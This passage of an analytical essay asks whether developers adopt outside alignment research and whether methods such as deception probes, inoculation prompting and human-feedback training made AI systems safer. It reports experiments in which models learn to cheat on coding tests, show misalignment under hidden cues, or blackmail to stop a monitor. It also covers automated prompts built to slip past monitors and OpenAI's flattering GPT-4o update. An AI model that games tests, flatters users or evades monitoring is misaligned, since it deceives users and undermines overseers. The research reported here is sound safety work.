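This is weak evidence that developers ignore outside work. The companies' papers attract many more citations on average, so they may contain more methods worth adopting. Developers also announce their own inventions more readily than they credit other people's. An outside result may also reach a product as part of a larger method. The selected Gemini probe, for example, builds on a rolling-window design and an attention design from earlier papers. Neither would appear in a table of adopted methods, although Google's team would have had more to invent without them.

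The table suggests that an outside team should give more thought to who will bring its result into a company. But cause and effect are hard to separate here, as with the industry links in medicine, because companies may hire people whose ideas they already intend to use. For the deception detector, the 0.4 for adoption might be too high for a team with no contacts at any developer and too low for a team that works closely with a developer's engineers.

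### What counts of papers can't measure

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It identifies 2,182 of them as AI safety research, and finds that 0.8 per cent of those, or about 17 papers, draw on deployed systems for evidence. The share among AI ethics papers was 4.8 per cent. These percentages are not adoption rates, because they describe the evidence the papers used rather than whether their results were put into use.

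The 0.8 per cent figure measures what kind of evidence a paper uses, so the rate of adoption could be much higher or much lower. The figure would include a paper that examines how a public chatbot treats its customers, even if no developer ever acted on it, but would exclude a paper that introduces a method on a small laboratory model, even if every developer adopted the method a year later.

A language model sorted the study's papers by title and abstract alone, so it would have missed any deployed system mentioned only in the main text. The study excludes preprints, workshops, journals and industry reports, where developers often announce deployments. It also defines safety narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control.

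Silva also reports that almost 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. If so few of them use evidence from deployed systems, most published methods reach developers with the link "it works under deployment conditions" untested. Google DeepMind's probes failed at that link when the team gave them prompts as long as real users can send.

Dividing the number of adopted methods by the number of papers does not give an adoption rate. Silva counts 761 papers on interpretability and 113 on scalable oversight, which includes debate and amplification. Many of these papers improve, test or criticise the same few methods, and some propose no method at all. A proper study would list the distinct methods published in a given year, follow each for a fixed period, and ask developers which they had used. Getting answers from developers would be the hardest step, because companies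 increasingly keep their research findings to themselves, according to Strauss and colleagues.

### Methods found by AI systems

AI systems now do some alignment research, which could shorten the early part of the chain. The closest example to a confirmed adoption of such work again comes from the Gemini project. Kramár and colleagues gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap between the original probe and the best possible performance.

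AlphaEvolve's final design performed about as well as the human-designed rolling-window probe. In a statistical comparison, the human design came out ahead 51 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't specify which design went into Gemini, so AlphaEvolve's can't be counted as adopted. No other method from an automated researcher in 2026 has a well-documented use in production.

The team reports that the search also took a lot of human work to set up the task, check results against measures that AlphaEvolve wasn't trying to improve, and fix what went wrong. When the team used the same system to write prompts that would slip past the monitors, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. An automated researcher can test thousands of ideas in the time a person takes to test a few, but somebody still has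 to check whether the winning idea works outside the test, and a developer has to deploy it.

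## Whether adopted alignment methods made systems safer

A developer can adopt a method that does nothing for safety or makes its systems more dangerous. A list of deployments therefore isn't evidence that the detector prevented harm other safeguards would have missed, so this last step in the detector plan needs separate evidence.

An adopted method's effect on safety should be measured against what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose a model with no safeguards would deceive its users in harmful ways 100 times a month. An output filter alone would cut that to 40, a detector alone to 35, and both together to 30. Compared with no safeguards, the detector prevents 65 harmful deceptions. But if the developer would have run the filter anyway, adding the detector prevents only 10 more, and replacing the filter with the detector prevents only 5 more.

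To measure properly whether a method made a system safer, a developer would run two otherwise identical versions, one with the method and one with the best alternative, and count the harm each does in real use. No developer seems to have published such a count for any of the six adopted methods. Training a frontier model twice is expensive, and few companies would want to offer the public a version they believed to be less safe. Developers usually publish test scores instead, which are useful only if the tests would reveal the harm.

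### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's November 2025 paper on inoculation prompting compared models trained with and without the method in the company's own reinforcement learning setting, which is fairly close to the right comparison. Dubiński and colleagues report the result as a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in emergent misalignment. However, the tests did not include the prompt the models had seen in training.

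Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the bad behaviour or only make it harder to find. They trained models on harmful material and applied one of three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, or changing the training prompts so that the behaviour seemed acceptable. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

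| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% (one question) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Answers typical of Hitler, with an inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

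The cues could be slight. The fish-recipe model gave some misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip but none to a user who was bored on a road trip. In the second and third rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

The dataset in the last row has 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on it without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked their name. The team then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, most of them almost never claimed to be Hitler, but with it they nearly always did. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when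 the test prompt was very similar to it.

Inoculation may still have been worthwhile in this case. Models trained on the Hitler data without it gave misaligned answers 11 per cent of the time. If that rate doesn't depend on the prompt, inoculation lowers the overall rate as long as the cue appears in fewer than about 71 per cent of conversations, since

0.29 × 6% + 0.71 × 13% = 11%

A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would record a rate of 6 per cent and miss the 13 per cent rate that appears with the cues. Finding the cues would require knowing which part of the training data was harmful, and often nobody knows that.

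### Results closer to production

The experiments above trained models on text the models had not written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and Anthropic's models also reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences using trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers.

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when it was trained on another model's. Prompts that were only similar or opposite in meaning no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

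Reasoning seemed to help too. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt fell from 18.4 per cent in the original experiment to 3.1 per cent when the training data included another model's reasoning. The rate was 6.3 per cent when the team kept only the final answers from that data, so most of the fall can't be due to the content of the reasoning.

These were small experiments, and none of them used reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides some evidence from reinforcement learning, which taught two small Qwen models to cheat on arithmetic puzzles. They cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time when a sentence in the prompt pointed to the loophole, and almost never without it. This is an improvement on cheating everywhere, but the developer has to rely on that sentence, or anything like it, never appearing in use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), in a review of earlier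 work, describes the method's protection against this kind of cheating as only partial.

### A substitute that passed its own tests

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used Llama 3.3, an open model, to repeat part of Anthropic's experiment. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in other scenarios, such as ones where they could frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still cheated, but they scored about as well on these scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat.

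Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, which would be useful if a developer could not control its later training. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that said cheating helps developers find flaws in their tests. Afterwards the model's answers described cheating favourably, even when questioners challenged them, so the training seemed to have instilled the new belief.

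When the model then went through the same reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs (higher is worse), compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores of the nine by chance only once in 126 times.

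A developer who judged the documents by what the model said about cheating would have adopted a method that made things worse. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misalignment. In a separate experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views had the intended effect, perhaps because the model had no earlier association to overcome.

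In their experiments, training on a repaired version of the same problems, where cheating was impossible, also kept misalignment low. A developer who could repair every flawed test would gain little from inoculation prompting, so the method's counterfactual value depends on how many flaws developers miss. Jose and Stastny cite another group's replication, which detected no benefit from the method in the models it tested.

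### Human feedback and flattery

Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a much larger GPT-3 model, which is good evidence that learning from human feedback makes models more helpful. Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing organisation METR, has cautioned that the method trains a model to please raters, so their approval probably overstates the gain.

There is also some evidence on harm. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the new models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent compared with 41) on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text. They also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but did not clearly improve on tests of social bias.

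GPT-3 is a weak comparison, though, because OpenAI's realistic alternative was the supervised training behind the models it sold for most of 2022. Christiano thinks the first model trained with the full method was a real but modest improvement over the last of those models.

Training on human feedback can also teach a model to flatter, because people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

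OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode is therefore better evidence against training on user ratings than against training on feedback in general.

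Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. The test rightly compared the new model with the one OpenAI would otherwise have kept, but it measured users' approval, which rises with flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results, and later called that decision wrong.

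### The charge that human feedback sped up the race

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that a model's success can make the world more dangerous even if the model behaves better in every conversation. He calls the launch of ChatGPT "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI" because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. He holds alignment researchers partly responsible, since they had developed the training method and worked on the product's predecessors. In his view, they kept finding reasons why work they wanted to do anyway would be good for safety.

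Christiano had answered an earlier version of this criticism in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solution and seen how it fails. Proposals such as debate also need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, and in 2017 many researchers thought this was impractical.

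He thought the effect on the pace of AI was small because other people would have developed the method or something equally good. He also thought ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was a convenient chatbot that showed the public how good language models had already become. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

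Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT's launch had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He attributed most of that effect to human feedback, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the public would have discovered what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if people attribute this much influence to every important event in AI, the shares will add up to far more than the total.

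The answer depends largely on whether ChatGPT would have done as well with supervised training alone. Ngo cites the contractors' preference as evidence that it would not, and describes the larger GPT-3 model in that comparison as having had supervised training. But the headline result in OpenAI's paper is a comparison with plain GPT-3, so it doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning added. Ngo also cites an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no training from human feedback and often gave unhinged answers. This example is more relevant, but Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

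Christiano also argued that slowing progress by avoiding human feedback would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, once companies noticed what they had missed. Ngo replied that people have used this argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI, each time assuming that something else would remain scarce. If that assumption is false, early progress adds to later progress.

Whichever side is right, the counterfactual has to apply to benefits as well as harms. If another company would have built the same method a year later, its inventors are responsible for only a year's worth of both the better behaviour and the extra competition. One commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the good effects in full while dismissing the bad ones as inevitable. Christiano's defence partly avoids this problem, because he mainly claims that the work helped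 later research. But that benefit depends on methods such as debate and amplification, which still have no documented production use.

A researcher who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight asked Ngo for a more careful account of the benefits, pointing out that current models could do far more damage than they do. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. He accepts that, if so, nobody can establish that the work did net harm either. He is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is more confident that a community that often achieves the opposite of its aims should not be trusted with power.

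Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he writes that training agents to maximize reward could motivate them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggest this danger is more than theoretical. His concern applies to every kind of reward, including automatic ones such as passing a coding test, so he isn't retracting his defence of human feedback.

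### When success may do harm

All the earlier calculations in the detector plan assumed that the end of the chain was good. Suppose instead that a chain reaches its end 10 per cent of the time, and that the outcome is then good (+1) with probability 0.7 and equally bad (−1) with probability 0.3. The expected value is

0.1 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1) = 0.04

A planner who counted every completed chain as a success would have put it at 0.10. If the bad outcome were three times as large as the good one, the expected value would be

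0.1 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) = −0.02

If the harm is L times the size of the benefit, the plan is worth pursuing only if the chance that a completed chain is good exceeds L / (1 + L). This threshold is one half when the harm and benefit are equal, and three quarters when the harm is three times as large.

This also means that strengthening a weak link can do harm. In the second case, doubling the chain probability from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the expected loss from 0.02 to 0.04. A team that spent its spare months persuading developers to adopt the method would make things worse, however weak that link was.

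Finding out whether an outcome is good can add more expected value than making it more likely. In the first example, a reliable test before deployment that stopped every bad outcome would raise the expected value from 0.04 to 0.07, the same gain as raising the chain probability from 10 to 17.5 per cent. Being able to reverse a decision also helps. If the developer withdrew a bad method after it had done a tenth of the damage, the expected value would be 0.067. OpenAI was able to withdraw a flattering model within days, but no one could have reversed the investment that followed ChatGPT.

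### When only the early links succeed

Some harms can occur before the end of the chain. Publishing the deception detector could reveal to attackers what it looks for. Adopting it could lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have held back, or to drop a human review that worked better. Each effect should be weighted by the probability of reaching the step where it occurs. The values below are invented, with the final benefit set at 1.

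| Point in the chain | Chance of reaching it | Value at that point | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is real, and the team publishes it | 80% | −0.01 | −0.008 |
| A developer adopts the detector | 9.6% | −0.1 | −0.010 |
| It prevents harm that other safeguards would have missed | 3.4% | +1 | +0.034 |
| Total | | | +0.016 |

Two harms that look small beside the benefit remove about half of the plan's value. If the harm from publication were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the total would be −0.016. Early harms have this large an effect because they are much more likely to happen than the final benefit. The plan is about 24 times as likely to produce a real finding as to prevent harm, so a publication harm just over 4 per cent as large as the final benefit is enough to cancel it.

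In Ngo's account of human feedback, the early steps produced a better product and attracted money, but the methods that were supposed to follow have not been developed. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both human feedback and debate, has written that technical safety work inside AI companies both makes systems safer and speeds up AI progress. He thinks the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

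A team can avoid some early harm by keeping a result private. The Anthropic researcher who replied to Ngo says he now publishes less, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable. But other developers can't use private results to make their models safer, and outsiders have less evidence for judging whether a method works.

Researchers also get little reward for withholding ideas that could advance AI capabilities. Another commenter describes a research group in Prague that in early 2023 noticed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group chose to work on theory instead of writing these ideas up, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Its decision may have slowed AI progress slightly or made no difference, since others soon had the same ideas.
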